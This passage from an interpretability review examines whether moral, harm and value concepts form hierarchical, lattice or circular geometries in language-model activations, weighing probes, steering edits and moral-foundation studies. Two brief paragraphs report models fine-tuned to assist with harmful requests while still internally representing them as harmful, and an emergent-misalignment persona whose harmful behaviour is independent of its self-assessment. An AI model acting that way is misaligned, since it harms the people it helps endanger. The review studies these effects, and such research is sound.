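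Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain where the similarity between siblings could come from. They score each pair of words by how much more often the two occur near each other than their separate frequencies would predict:

M\*(i, j) = (P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) / ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)).

Here P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur within a short stretch of text, and P(i) and P(j) are their individual probabilities. A score of 0 means that the words occur together no more often than expected by chance. Nava and Wyart assume that the score depends only on the number of steps between the words in WordNet and falls as that number grows. In real text, the average score falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps. Word2vec's vectors follow from the main axes of the table of scores, so this assumption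 determines their geometry.

Four words with invented scores are enough to show the effect. Each word has a score of 1 with itself, 0.4 with its sibling and 0.1 with each word in the other branch. Each axis in the table below assigns a plus or a minus to the words, and its weight is how much the vectors vary along it.

| Axis | Bird | Fish | Flower | Tree | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| what all four share | + | + | + | + | 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.6 |
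| animals against plants | + | + | − | − | 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.2 |
| bird against fish | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| flower against tree | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |

The broad split between animals and plants has twice the weight of the finer splits. Nava and Wyart prove that the main splits are ordered from coarse to fine in complete binary trees of any depth, if the score is positive and falls with distance.

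With the same numbers, if the animal vector is the average of bird and fish, its dot product with bird is (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7, and its dot product with itself is also 0.7. Animal is therefore perpendicular to bird minus animal. This follows without any assumption about steering or about a model needing to change one concept without changing another.

To test the order of the splits, Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words from WordNet for each starting word. The main axes of both word2vec and Gemma 2B matched the predicted axes substantially better than they did when the word labels were shuffled. Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' test, with independent 70% samples, on vectors built only from the fitted co-occurrence curve. The cosines between parents and child-specific components clustered near zero, as they do in Gemma, while shuffled parents gave cosines well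 away from zero. Even without noise, the angles were not exactly 90 degrees.

On this account the hierarchy is real, but it can arise without a dedicated mechanism in the model. Its origin makes little difference to an edit at the last layer, because the effect depends only on the vectors. The origin matters more for what a general harm vector would contain. "Victim", "police", "hospital" and "rescue" tend to occur near harm words, so co-occurrence would draw them toward "harm" even though they do not name harms.

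It is also unclear how far the theory extends to moral words. Nava and Wyart limited their candidates to words with a single sense, and many moral words, such as "care", "right" and "fair", have several. They prove their results for word2vec and leave open how training a modern language model leads to the same geometry.

### Parents and children in the middle layers

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looks for hierarchies in the middle layers of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers learned a linear map from the activation for a child to the activation for its parent, for example from "Osaka" to "Japan" in the phrase "Osaka is part of". Inverting the map gives a direction for each parent. They learned separate maps for each level and each of five domains, using only facts that the model already knew. For locations,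 they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa.

They measured how often the directions picked out the correct parent and whether an edit could change the model's answer. To test the edit, they took a prompt such as "Paris is part of", subtracted the direction for France from the activation for "Paris" and added the direction for Germany. They counted the edit as a success if Germany became more probable than France. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, alongside those for a simpler method that uses the average activation of a parent's children.

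| Domain | Correct parent, learned map | Correct parent, average | Successful edits, learned map | Successful edits, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Persons | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Organizations | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

These edits are better evidence than angles because they show that the directions affect what the model predicts. The results also depend heavily on the method. For persons, the average found the correct parent almost half the time but changed the answer in only a tenth of cases. Results vary by model too. For organisms, the success rate of edits fell to 0.12 in Qwen3 14B on the examples that all four models knew.

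The results are only partly encouraging for moral concepts. Research topics, the most abstract of the five domains, had the lowest success rate for edits in Llama 3.1 8B, and moral concepts are abstract too. The hierarchical information occupied about 150 to 250 dimensions out of several thousand, and each domain tended to have its own set of dimensions, although the arrangement within each set was similar. A hierarchy of animals or places is therefore weak evidence for one of harms. The edits also exchanged one parent for another, so they did not test whether changing a parent changes all of its children.

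### Why the angle between two probes can mislead

Most studies of moral concepts compare the directions of trained probes, which can differ greatly from the directions the model uses to store the concepts. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates the two. In its framework, an activation is a sum of representation vectors, one per concept, each multiplied by the strength of its concept in the text. A probe vector recovers that strength through a dot product. For a clean reading, the probe for fraud must be nearly perpendicular to the representation vector for violence, but the two representation vectors need not be perpendicular to each other, nor do the two probes need to be.

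A small invented example shows how far apart the two can be:

- The representation vectors are fraud = (1, 0) and violence = (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.8.
- The probe for fraud is (1, −4/3). Its dot product is 1 with fraud and 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 with violence.
- The probe for violence is (0, 5/3). Its dot product is 0 with fraud and 1 with violence.
- The cosine between the two probes is −0.8.

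The vectors that the model adds to its activations for fraud and violence are closely aligned, but the probes alone would suggest that the two concepts are near opposites. Garg and colleagues prove that, with many concepts, the representation vectors can be highly correlated with one another, and so can the probes, while every probe still works. They also prove that bounding the length of the vectors limits how strange such arrangements can become. In the example the probes have a length of 1.67, and longer probes amplify noise.

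Real probes also depend on their training texts. A probe trained to tell fraud from neutral text gets no examples of violence, so nothing makes it perpendicular to the violence vector. A difference of averages is closer to the representation vector if the two groups of texts differ only in the concept. Reblitz-Richardson found a lower average cosine for the six moral foundations with probe weights than with differences of averages, as we would expect from this framework. Differences of averages are more relevant for predicting the effect of steering, because steering adds to the activation, as a representation vector does.

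### Which observations are evidence of a hierarchy

The controls make it possible to sort the usual measurements by what they would show if the concepts formed no hierarchy at all.

| Observation | Result without a hierarchy | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The parent is perpendicular to the difference between two children | the same | none |
| The parent is perpendicular to the child minus the parent, with nested word lists | the same | none |
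| The same right angle, with independent samples | a cosine of about −0.2 | some |
| Several concepts form a simplex | the same, even for nonsense categories | none |
| Siblings have a clearly positive cosine | near 0 for shuffled words, higher for words of a similar kind | good, if it exceeds a matched baseline |
| Changing the parent shifts the model's choice between parents and leaves the balance among the children alone | no large shift between parents | strong |

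Near-zero cosines between the representation vectors of sibling concepts are evidence against a large shared parent component. If the vectors for fraud and violence were almost perpendicular, they could share very little of a general harm vector, and editing that vector would change little in either. The same cosine between two probes would not justify that conclusion.

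## Do moral and harm concepts form the kind of hierarchy that the theory assumes?

Park and colleagues prove the right angles only for nested concepts, where every word for the child concept is also a word for the parent, as with mammal and animal. Many pairs of moral concepts aren't nested this way.

"Fraud" fits fairly well under "harm". "Embezzlement", "phishing" and "swindle" all name harms, and the exceptions are marginal, such as a forgery that gets a refugee across a border. "Betrayal" fits badly under "harm", because a defector may betray a brutal regime, and an informer who betrays a gang may prevent a murder. "Honesty" doesn't fit under "kindness" at all, since bluntness is a kind of honesty and is often unkind.

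If only some betrayal words are harm words, an edit to harm affects them unevenly. In the earlier example with harm at (2, 0, 0), adding the harm vector multiplied the odds of a harm word against any other word by about 55. If "treachery" counts as a harm word and "defector" doesn't, the edit also multiplies the odds of "treachery" against "defector" by about 55, when it should raise all the betrayal words together. The harm vector is also no longer at a right angle to betrayal minus harm. Suppose 60% of the betrayal words are harm words, and the betrayal vector is the plain average of its words. Each harm word has a dot product of 4 with the harm vector and the other betrayal words have 0, so betrayal has a dot product of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 with it. Harm has a dot product of 4 with itself, so the dot product of betrayal minus harm with harm is 2.4 − 4 = −1.6 instead of 0.

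### Acts that fall under several concepts

A nurse who swaps a patient's painkillers for saline and sells them harms the patient, defrauds the hospital and betrays both. A tree gives each concept one parent, so it has to put this act in one place. Even phrases written to isolate one standard can involve another. For *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) wrote pairs of short phrases meant to differ by a single standard, such as morality, prudence or etiquette. Five annotators rated 242 pairs without knowing the intended standard, and the researchers dropped 15 in which a second standard seemed as relevant as the first. Ordinary texts mix standards more. Reblitz-Richardson computed directions for moral dilemmas, and each overlapped 2.7 times as much with the directions of the two foundations in conflict as with those of mismatched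 foundations. Most of each dilemma's direction, however, was specific to the conflict.

Moral concepts also apply to whole situations more than to words. Liga and colleagues compared "Driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt" with the same phrase about "your own seatbelt". The first is a moral failing and the second is mostly imprudent, though no moral word distinguishes them. They wrote 23 such pairs and asked 14 open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, what each phrase was "a matter of". In 84% of the pairs, the models gave more probability to moral words for the phrase about endangering someone else. A classifier trained on the models' activations for other phrases identified the moral phrase in a pair 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

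We could replace the word lists with sets of situations, so that fraud falls under harm if every situation that involves fraud also involves harm. Experiments that average activations over example texts in effect do this. But Park and colleagues' proof relies on each word having a fixed vector at the model's output. Situations have no such vectors, so the proof doesn't cover them, and the right angles remain a hypothesis to test.

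### Salience, evaluation and disposition

Researchers use "moral direction" and "harm direction" for different things, and each would be a different parent concept in the hierarchy. Liga and colleagues use the sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a model might complete with "justified" or "wrong". The sentence has moral salience because it raises a moral question, whatever the answer, and the answer is a moral evaluation. A harmful disposition is a tendency of the model itself, such as urging a user to steal someone else's medicine.

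| Parent | What it covers in the theft example | What a clean edit would change | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral salience | the theft is a moral matter | whether the model treats it as moral or merely practical | the verdict, if the model still gives one |
| Moral evaluation | the theft is wrong or justified | the verdict | the recognition that the matter is moral |
| Harmful disposition | the model would encourage or assist a theft | the model's advice and actions | the verdict on someone else's theft |

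Edits to real models have less clear-cut effects. To change salience, Liga and colleagues computed the average activation on moral phrases minus the average on phrases about other norms, and added the difference to the models' activations. When asked whether a matter was moral, all 14 models became more likely to say yes. When the prompt asked only for a judgment, the same edit lowered the rating of everything, including rude remarks and bad harvests. The researchers also removed a direction associated with moral words from eight of the smaller models. In seven of them, this weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11% and other verdicts less or not at all. Salience therefore affects the verdict, but only a little.

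Moral evaluation may not be a separate concept in these models. A direction computed from non-moral judgments, such as careful against careless, raised the rating of moral, non-moral and purely descriptive phrases alike in all 14 models. Directions computed separately from moral and from other norms had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.94 with each other. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling the ten that most affected moral verdicts in each model removed a median of 23% of the models' preference for the better moral phrase and 28% of their preference for the better phrase under other norms. These results suggest that the parent of "wrong" is a concept as broad as "bad". An edit intended to make a model judge theft more harshly might also make it judge ugly murals more harshly.

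These experiments measured the next word after a short English phrase, so they did not test disposition. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) defines disposition by contrasting an evil assistant, which endorses or purposely advances harm, with a humane one, which can discuss disturbing subjects candidly for a legitimate purpose. By this definition, a crime historian's texts are high in moral salience but show no harmful disposition.

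The best evidence that a model's judgment of a request can differ from its conduct concerns refusals. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied three chat models of seven to eight billion parameters. It gave them harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and asked whether each request could cause harm. Steering along a harmfulness direction pushed the models to answer that it could. Steering along a refusal direction still produced "No", which is a refusal in form but judges the request harmless. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also barely changed their internal representation of harmfulness, so a model can still represent a request as harmful while helping with it. Refusal is only one part of a disposition, though, and a model that doesn't refuse may be obedient without being malicious.

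*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports a preliminary result that suggests the same. In models that behave harmfully after fine-tuning, the direction for harmful behaviour was nearly perpendicular to the direction for the model's self-assessment. Random directions in a space with so many dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular too, so this is only weak evidence that the two are independent.

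The choice of training texts determines which parent concept a study measures. Reblitz-Richardson's probes separate moral from neutral sentences, so they measure moral salience. Park, Jeong and colleagues' general harm vector comes from requests with similar wording but opposite intent, so it is closer to an evaluation of the request.

Even a direction that seems to represent salience can turn out to represent something simpler. Liga and colleagues found 91 features in a sparse autoencoder for Llama 3.2 1B that seemed to detect moral content but mostly responded to the word "morally". The features' average activation was 0.150 on moral prompts that ended in "morally" and 0.001 on neutral prompts. Ending the neutral prompts in "morally" raised the average on those prompts to 0.096, and ending the moral prompts in "typically" instead lowered the average on those to 0.007.

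### Candidate trees

Lists of harm categories, such as the 11 categories of Park, Jeong and colleagues, come closest to the nested lists that the theory requires. Developers and researchers choose the categories because they are harmful, so each falls under "harm" almost by definition. But the categories overlap. For example, criminals use malware to commit fraud, and harassment can turn into violence. Park and colleagues' proof that categories form a simplex assumes that the values exclude one another, and these harm categories don't.

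The moral foundations fit under salience, not evaluation. The care foundation covers both comforting a crying child and mocking one, so "care" is a kind of moral matter but not a kind of right or wrong. Moral Foundations Theory also has a middle level that separates "individualizing" foundations, which protect individuals, from "binding" ones, which hold groups together. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of this split in his probes, but his test could not have confirmed it. Six foundations divide into two groups of three in only 10 ways, so even the best possible result would occur by chance one time in ten.

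Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, used a revised version of the theory that puts care and equality in one family and the remaining four foundations in another. When the vectors were differences of averages, cosines were about 0.10 higher within families than across them in both Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In raw activations, the gap was about 0.001 or less. This is a hint of a middle level, but there are only 15 ways to choose two foundations out of six, so a chance match is hard to exclude too.

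Lists of virtues, such as honesty, courage and kindness, suggest "virtue" as a parent concept. This parent is evaluative, because calling a trait a virtue praises it. It also concerns character more than single acts. The word lists fit it loosely, since "daring" is a word for courage but a bank robber can also be daring. Virtues can also conflict within one act, as when a doctor has to choose between a frank answer and a gentle one.

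### Overlapping concepts as a lattice

A lattice allows a concept to have several parents. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* defines a concept by its attributes, whereas Park and colleagues define it by its members. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and everything beyond the threshold along that direction has the attribute. A concept with several attributes is the region where all of them hold, so adding an attribute makes the concept narrower. Any two concepts have a "meet", which covers what falls under both, and a "join", which is the narrowest concept that includes both.

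This suits the nurse's case better than a tree does. Embezzlement needs both the attributes "causes harm" and "breaks trust", assault needs only harm, and informing on a gang may need only the breach of trust. If an edit pushed every activation down the harm direction until nothing counted as harm, assault would lose its only moral attribute, embezzlement would keep one of two, and informing on a gang would be unaffected. An edit to the parent concept would therefore affect many moral concepts but remove all the moral attributes from only some of them.

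The evidence for the lattice comes from a test that used WordNet concepts, with attributes supplied by GPT-4o, and predicted from activations which concepts fall under which others. In Llama 3.1 8B, the method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 77 out of 100 for animals, 68 for events and 70 for cognition, compared with about 50 for random guesses. The test didn't include a moral domain, but the lower scores for abstract subjects suggest that the method might also do worse on moral concepts than on animals. The gap between abstract and physical subjects may shrink with scale, since larger Llama 3 models improved much more on the abstract ones.

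### Values in a circle

The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged basic human values in a circle, where neighbouring values have compatible motives and opposite values conflict. His theory began with ten values, such as benevolence, power and security, drawn from questionnaires that 9,140 students and teachers answered in 20 countries. A refined version has 19. *Whose Values?* (2025) points out that the theory also describes a branching hierarchy, which first separates outcomes for oneself from outcomes for others, then divides into four broad groups. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) treats the circle as a soft constraint when it labels texts, because a text can express opposing values at once.

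In a pure circle, opposed values point in opposite directions. Evenly spaced vectors of equal length average to zero, so they have no common component that could serve as a parent. Raising one value lowers its opposite, so no single edit raises all of them.

Several studies have looked for the circle inside language models. For each of 20 values, Abootorabi and colleagues computed a steering vector from 200 pairs of answers. Each pair had one answer expressing the value and one neutral answer to the same question. If the values lie evenly on a circle, neighbours are 18 degrees apart, and the vectors of two values k steps apart have a cosine of cos(k × 18°). In Qwen3.5-9B, the rank correlation between the measured and predicted cosines was 0.46 for vectors computed as differences of averages and 0.51 for a variant that uses sparse autoencoders. Three methods that optimise a vector directly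 for the desired output steered about as well but had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.12. After instruction tuning, the best correlation fell to 0.33.

A correlation of 0.51 shows a partial circle. Its p-value, below 10⁻¹³, exaggerates the certainty because the test treats the 190 pairs of values as independent, although they come from only 20 vectors. More importantly for our question, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of the 20 vectors before measuring the angles, which removes any component that all the values share. They also found that, for the methods with the better circles, steering toward one value raised its neighbours and lowered its opposites. But they subtracted averages there too, which removes any effect that steering has on all values alike. Their results are compatible with a large general "values" component or with none.

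*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern for the original ten values in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Two axes accounted for 72.5% of the variation among the ten value directions, compared with about 22% for ten unrelated vectors, and values from the same broad group lay close together. The four broad groups matched Schwartz's circle well (R² of about 0.6 to 0.7). This analysis also removes the average, as is standard for the method.

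*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) reports evidence against the circle. Values in the same group had similar directions, but so did some opposed values, such as security and self-direction. The paper interprets this as a conflict between the model's understanding of values and the human one. A shared parent concept would also give opposed values similar directions, because both are values.

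### What a hierarchy would look like in the measurements

If moral concepts form a tree under one parent, three things should hold together. The siblings should have positive cosines of similar size. Each child minus the parent should be perpendicular to the parent. And an edit to the parent should move every child by the same amount. The other shapes predict different combinations:

| Shape | Cosines among specific concepts | Specific concept minus the general one | Edit to the general concept |
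|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with one parent | positive and similar | perpendicular to the parent | moves every child equally |
| Lattice | positive where concepts share attributes, otherwise near 0 | perpendicular only if the concept has the general attribute | moves only concepts with that attribute |
| Circle | from near 1 for neighbours to −1 for opposites | no general concept to subtract | none possible |
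| Circle around a shared core | higher for neighbours than for opposites | perpendicular to the core | moves every value equally |

The size of the cosines shows how much the siblings share. Suppose each child is a vector of length 1 that combines a common direction p with a direction rᵢ of its own. All these directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Let s be the part of each child's squared length that lies along p, the shared fraction:

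uᵢ = √s p + √(1 − s) rᵢ

The squared length of uᵢ is s + (1 − s) = 1, as required. In the dot product of two different children, every term that contains rᵢ or rⱼ is zero, so only the common part is left:

uᵢ · uⱼ = √s × √s = s

Since both vectors have length 1, this dot product is their cosine, so the pairwise cosine equals the shared fraction. If fraud and violence have a cosine of 0.25, a quarter of each one's squared length is common to both, and ablating the common direction leaves three quarters. Each has a cosine of √0.25 = 0.5 with the parent, so the cosine between a child and its parent is larger than the fraction they share.

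The derivation assumes that the children's own parts are perpendicular to one another, which Park and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee. If the own parts lie on a circle instead, the cosine between two values is s + (1 − s) cos θ, where s is the shared fraction and θ is the angle between the two values on the circle. With a shared fraction of 0.7, even exact opposites have a cosine of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which could explain why security and self-direction are similar.

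The average cosine can also be positive when the concepts have no common parent. Take six concepts in two groups of three, with cosines of 0.6 within each group and 0 between the groups. Six of the 15 pairs are within a group, so the average is 6 × 0.6 / 15 = 0.24. Six concepts that all share 24% of their squared length have the same average. But in the grouped case no direction is common to all six, and an edit to one group's common part would leave the other group unchanged. The full set of pairwise cosines can distinguish these two cases.

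## Do the moral foundations share a general moral direction?

If six moral concepts share one parent, every pair of them should overlap, not only the pairs within a subgroup. Reblitz-Richardson's six moral-foundation directions meet this condition, since all 15 pairwise cosines are positive at every layer of OLMo-2 1B. The cosines average about 0.26 in the middle of the model. It is harder to tell what the six have in common, because several things besides morality could produce an average of that size.

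### Six probes and fifteen cosines

Reblitz-Richardson used 240 pairs of sentences, 40 for each foundation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote them from handwritten examples. One sentence in each pair raises a moral issue, and the other is neutral but similar in length, grammar and topic. He trained each probe on 32 pairs and kept eight for testing. He then repeated the work on two other models from the same developer, Ai2. OLMoE has as many layers as OLMo-2 1B but divides each into 64 "experts" and uses eight of them per token. OLMo-2 7B has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. None of the three models was trained as a chat assistant.

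Every probe reached a perfect score on held-out sentences in at least one layer of OLMo-2 1B. With so few test sentences, though, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%, and accuracy doesn't show how the directions relate to one another. The cosines do. These are the values for layer 7:

| | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
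| Fairness | | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Liberty | | | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Loyalty | | | | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Authority | | | | | 0.30 |

The layer averages of the cosine run from 0.22 to 0.27 in OLMo-2 1B, from 0.22 to 0.29 in OLMoE and from 0.19 to 0.24 in OLMo-2 7B. If the foundations' own parts are perpendicular to one another, the cosine equals the shared fraction, so about a quarter of each direction's squared length is common to all six foundations and the rest is specific to one. Ablating the common part would shorten each vector by only about 14%, since √0.74 is 0.86. The table fits the assumption of perpendicular parts only roughly. Loyalty and authority, for instance, seem to share something beyond the common part.

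In practice, a researcher would have to estimate the common direction, most simply by averaging the six foundation directions. That average also contains a little of what is specific to each foundation. For k directions with an average cosine of c, ablating their average removes a fraction (1 + (k − 1)c)/k of each one's squared length. With six directions and a cosine of 0.26, that is 38% rather than 26%, and even six unrelated directions would lose 17%. Reblitz-Richardson measured nearly the same figure, 0.379, as the share of variation along the leading axis of the six directions. He correctly notes that this figure follows from the average cosine and isn't a second piece of evidence.

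### Where the overlap could come from

Any probe that separates striking sentences from bland ones might pick up "striking" along with its own concept. To check this, Reblitz-Richardson trained six non-moral probes in the same way, using the same number of pairs and matching each sentence with a neutral twin. The probes covered sentiment, register (the formality of the style), grammaticality, tense, number and topic. All six reached perfect peak accuracy, but their average cosine was 0.013. The gap between the moral and non-moral averages was 0.223, with a 95% interval of 0.202 to 0.244 from resampling the sentence pairs.

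The neutral twins turn out to matter a great deal. When he replaced them with one set of 40 neutral statements for all six non-moral concepts, the average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure. A short calculation shows why. Let **a** and **b** be the average activations for two unrelated concepts and **n** the average for the shared neutral set, and suppose all three are perpendicular with length 1. The two concept directions are then **a** − **n** and **b** − **n**, and their dot product is

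(a − n) · (b − n) = a·b − a·n − n·b + n·n = 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1.

Each direction has length √2, so their cosine is 1/2. They overlap because both point away from the same neutral text, even though the concepts have nothing in common. The calculation uses differences of averages and the measured value comes from probes, but the two values are close. Any study that contrasts several moral concepts with a single baseline will find some overlap of this kind.

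The matched control therefore shows that the method doesn't create the overlap. It is weaker evidence that the overlap is unusual, because tense and topic have no obvious common parent and their cosine should be near zero. A closer comparison would use six members of one non-moral family, such as six sports or six illnesses. If those also had cosines of about 0.26, the result would fit the theory of Park and colleagues well, but there would be no reason to call the overlap distinctively moral.

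The size of the shared part also depends on the method, averaging 0.22 with probe weights and 0.41 with differences of averages. For any one foundation, the directions from these two methods had a cosine of about 0.7. A third method, which looks for the main axis of variation among the 32 pair differences, failed because that axis captured only 8% to 11% of the variation. The 0.41 average is more relevant for steering, but Reblitz-Richardson reports the matched control only for probe weights, so it is not clear how much of that average would remain in a comparison with non-moral concepts.

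He also tried to replicate the result on texts he had not generated, the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which are short scenarios that psychologists wrote and tested on human respondents. Using the five best-classified vignettes per foundation, he found average cosines from 0.42 to 0.62 in OLMo-2 7B. He attributes the high values to the small sample. But he computed these directions against a shared neutral baseline, a method that gave unrelated concepts a cosine of 0.53, so the positive cosines provide almost no evidence of a general moral direction.

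The agreement between the two datasets is a more useful figure from the same test. For each foundation, the direction computed from the vignettes had a cosine of between 0.07 (authority) and 0.21 (liberty) with the direction computed from his own sentences. These cosines are well above chance in 4,096 dimensions but very low for two measurements of one concept. He doesn't report whether the care direction from one dataset is closer to the other dataset's care direction than to its loyalty direction, so the agreement could reflect morality in general.

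### Why five dimensions prove little

Reblitz-Richardson also measured how many dimensions the six directions occupy. He subtracted their average and counted the main axes needed to cover 90% of the remaining variation. He found five at every layer of every model. Six concepts that form a simplex, as in the theory of Park and colleagues, span five dimensions, so the count seems to confirm the theory.

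He acknowledges that six random directions give the same answer, and the untrained model does too. The subtraction leaves at most five axes. If the six directions are about equally far apart, each axis carries about 20% of the variation, so four axes cover about 80% and the count has to be five.

He still says the count rules out a collapse into one moral direction, but it doesn't, because subtracting the average removes the common component, whatever its size. Even if the six directions were nearly identical, with pairwise cosines of 0.95, the remainder would still be a regular simplex with five equal axes. The evidence against collapse is that the actual cosines are far below 0.95.

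### How the shared part forms during training

Ai2 publishes early versions of OLMo-2 1B, saved every 1,000 steps of training. Reblitz-Richardson trained his six probes on 37 of them and averaged the cosines over layers 6 to 15.

| Training step | Average cosine | Average probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 0.96 to 0.98 |

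The overlap appears within the first few thousand steps, peaks at about a third and then slowly declines to about a quarter in the fully trained model. We would expect this if the model learns the broad distinction between moral and other text first and the finer distinctions later. It also fits Nava and Wyart's account, in which broad distinctions explain more of the variation in word co-occurrence than fine ones do.

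The rise is large enough to trust, but the decline is less certain. In an earlier analysis that did not fix the probes' random starting point, the averages jumped between about 0.28 and 0.38 from one saved version of the model to another. Fixing the starting point removed these jumps, but they were twice as large as the decline from 0.34 to 0.29, so the analysis needs repeating with several starting points to check the decline. Training the non-moral probes on the early versions would also help, since all of a model's concepts may be cruder and overlap more early in training.

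### Dilemmas are not mixtures of two foundations

In Park and colleagues' polytope, a point on the edge between two corners is a weighted mixture of two concepts. A dilemma that sets care against authority might lie on the edge between those two corners. Reblitz-Richardson tested a version of this idea with 300 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because the approved procedure would mean hours more agony. He trained a probe for each of the 15 pairs and measured the fraction of its squared length that lay in the plane of the two foundations. A probe that was a mixture of the two would score 1.

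| Model | Plane of the dilemma's own two foundations | Plane of two other foundations |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.118 | 0.044 |
| OLMoE | 0.118 | 0.045 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.090 | 0.032 |

The scores in the table are somewhat inflated because they come from the best layer for each dilemma. Averaged over all layers of OLMo-2 1B, they are 0.091 and 0.039, compared with about 0.001 for a random direction. The overlap with the right pair of foundations is therefore real, but about 88% of a dilemma's direction lies outside the plane even at the best layer. Widening the plane to the space of all six foundations raises the layer average only from 0.091 to 0.109. The dilemmas therefore lie outside the polytope and far from the space that contains it.

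The small part that lies in the plane behaves like a mixture. The two foundations contribute about equally to it in 14 of the 15 pairs, and sanctity dominates fairness in the other. Dilemmas that share a foundation are also more alike, with an average cosine of 0.273, against 0.196 for dilemmas that share none. The overlap between dilemmas with no shared foundation could be a general moral component or simply the form of a dilemma.

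Reblitz-Richardson interprets most of the remaining 88% as the conflict itself, "moral tension" rather than a settled judgment. Another explanation is style, since the dilemmas are short stories and the sentences that define the foundations are plain statements. He attributes a separate split between the two sets of directions to this difference. The vignettes also suggest that we should expect little overlap across texts. Two estimates of the same foundation had a cosine of 0.21, which means they share only about 4% of their squared length. By that standard 12% is not low, though the comparison is rough because those estimates came from a different model and method and from very few texts. Stories that involve one foundation and no conflict would help distinguish the two explanations.

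### Separable axes and a shared part can both exist

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* covers larger models and draws a stronger conclusion. It studies 14 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half of them base models and half tuned to follow instructions. GPT-5 mini expanded the same psychologists' vignettes to about 200 per foundation, and experts reviewed the results. The study leaves out liberty and adds a category of harmless breaches of social norms. Each foundation's vector is the average activation on its vignettes minus the average on a contrast set, which is either the social-norm category or another foundation.

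They then projected human-labelled Reddit posts onto these vectors and compared the scores of posts about each foundation with those of a non-moral baseline. They measured separation as the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other's, divided by the typical spread within a group. At the best layer, the seven base models had separations between 0.16 and 0.71 for every foundation. They conclude that the foundations emerge from ordinary next-word training, and that later tuning strengthens them in some model families and weakens them in others. For example, tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's separation on care by 0.35 and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's separation on all five foundations.

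On real posts the separation between these axes is modest, although the paper calls them "highly separable". In the median base model, a random post about authority, the best-separated foundation, scored above a random baseline post about 61% of the time. For loyalty the figure was 56%, and chance is 50%. The vectors are also unstable across layers. In a third of the layers of the base Llama-3.1-8B, on average, moral posts scored below the baseline instead of above it. Tuning reduced that share to 4%.

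The researchers read separability as support for moral pluralism, the view that morality has several irreducible dimensions, over the view that all moral judgment comes down to perceived harm. The argument has a gap. Suppose that every foundation consists of a general part g and a part of its own, so that care is g + c and authority is g + a. The contrast between them is

(g + c) − (g + a) = c − a,

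and the general part has disappeared. However large g is, posts about care and posts about authority can still separate along c − a. With the shared fraction of about a quarter that Reblitz-Richardson found, the two concepts would be easy to tell apart and would still have a common parent.

Separation also doesn't rule out a single dimension of harm. If posts about care simply described more harm than posts about loyalty, the two groups would separate along one harm axis. To rule this out, the contrasts between different pairs of foundations must point in different directions. Reblitz-Richardson's low cosines are better evidence against a single axis, though only for the OLMo models.

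For four of the models, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* used sparse autoencoders to find the ten features in each layer whose directions were closest to each foundation's. GPT-5.1 described the texts that activated these features, and human experts checked the descriptions. Care divided into features for physical suffering and for emotional distress, and authority into features for government regulation and for organisational roles. This looks like another level of the hierarchy, but many of the matches are loose. One "authority" feature responds to the word "assistant" in job titles, and one "fairness" feature responds to the quality of scientific evidence. No feature could be confidently matched to loyalty. The study also doesn't count the features that appear on several foundations' lists, which would be a direct way to look for a shared part.

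### The foundations do not group as the psychology predicts

Moral Foundations Theory groups care, fairness and liberty as individualizing foundations, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as binding foundations. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence that these groups form a middle level of the hierarchy in OLMo-2 1B, but his test was too weak to rule it out. The average cosine within groups differed from the average between them by at most 0.014 and was sometimes lower, and the p-value was never below 0.40. He didn't check whether the test would detect groups planted on purpose, so it could have missed a small effect.

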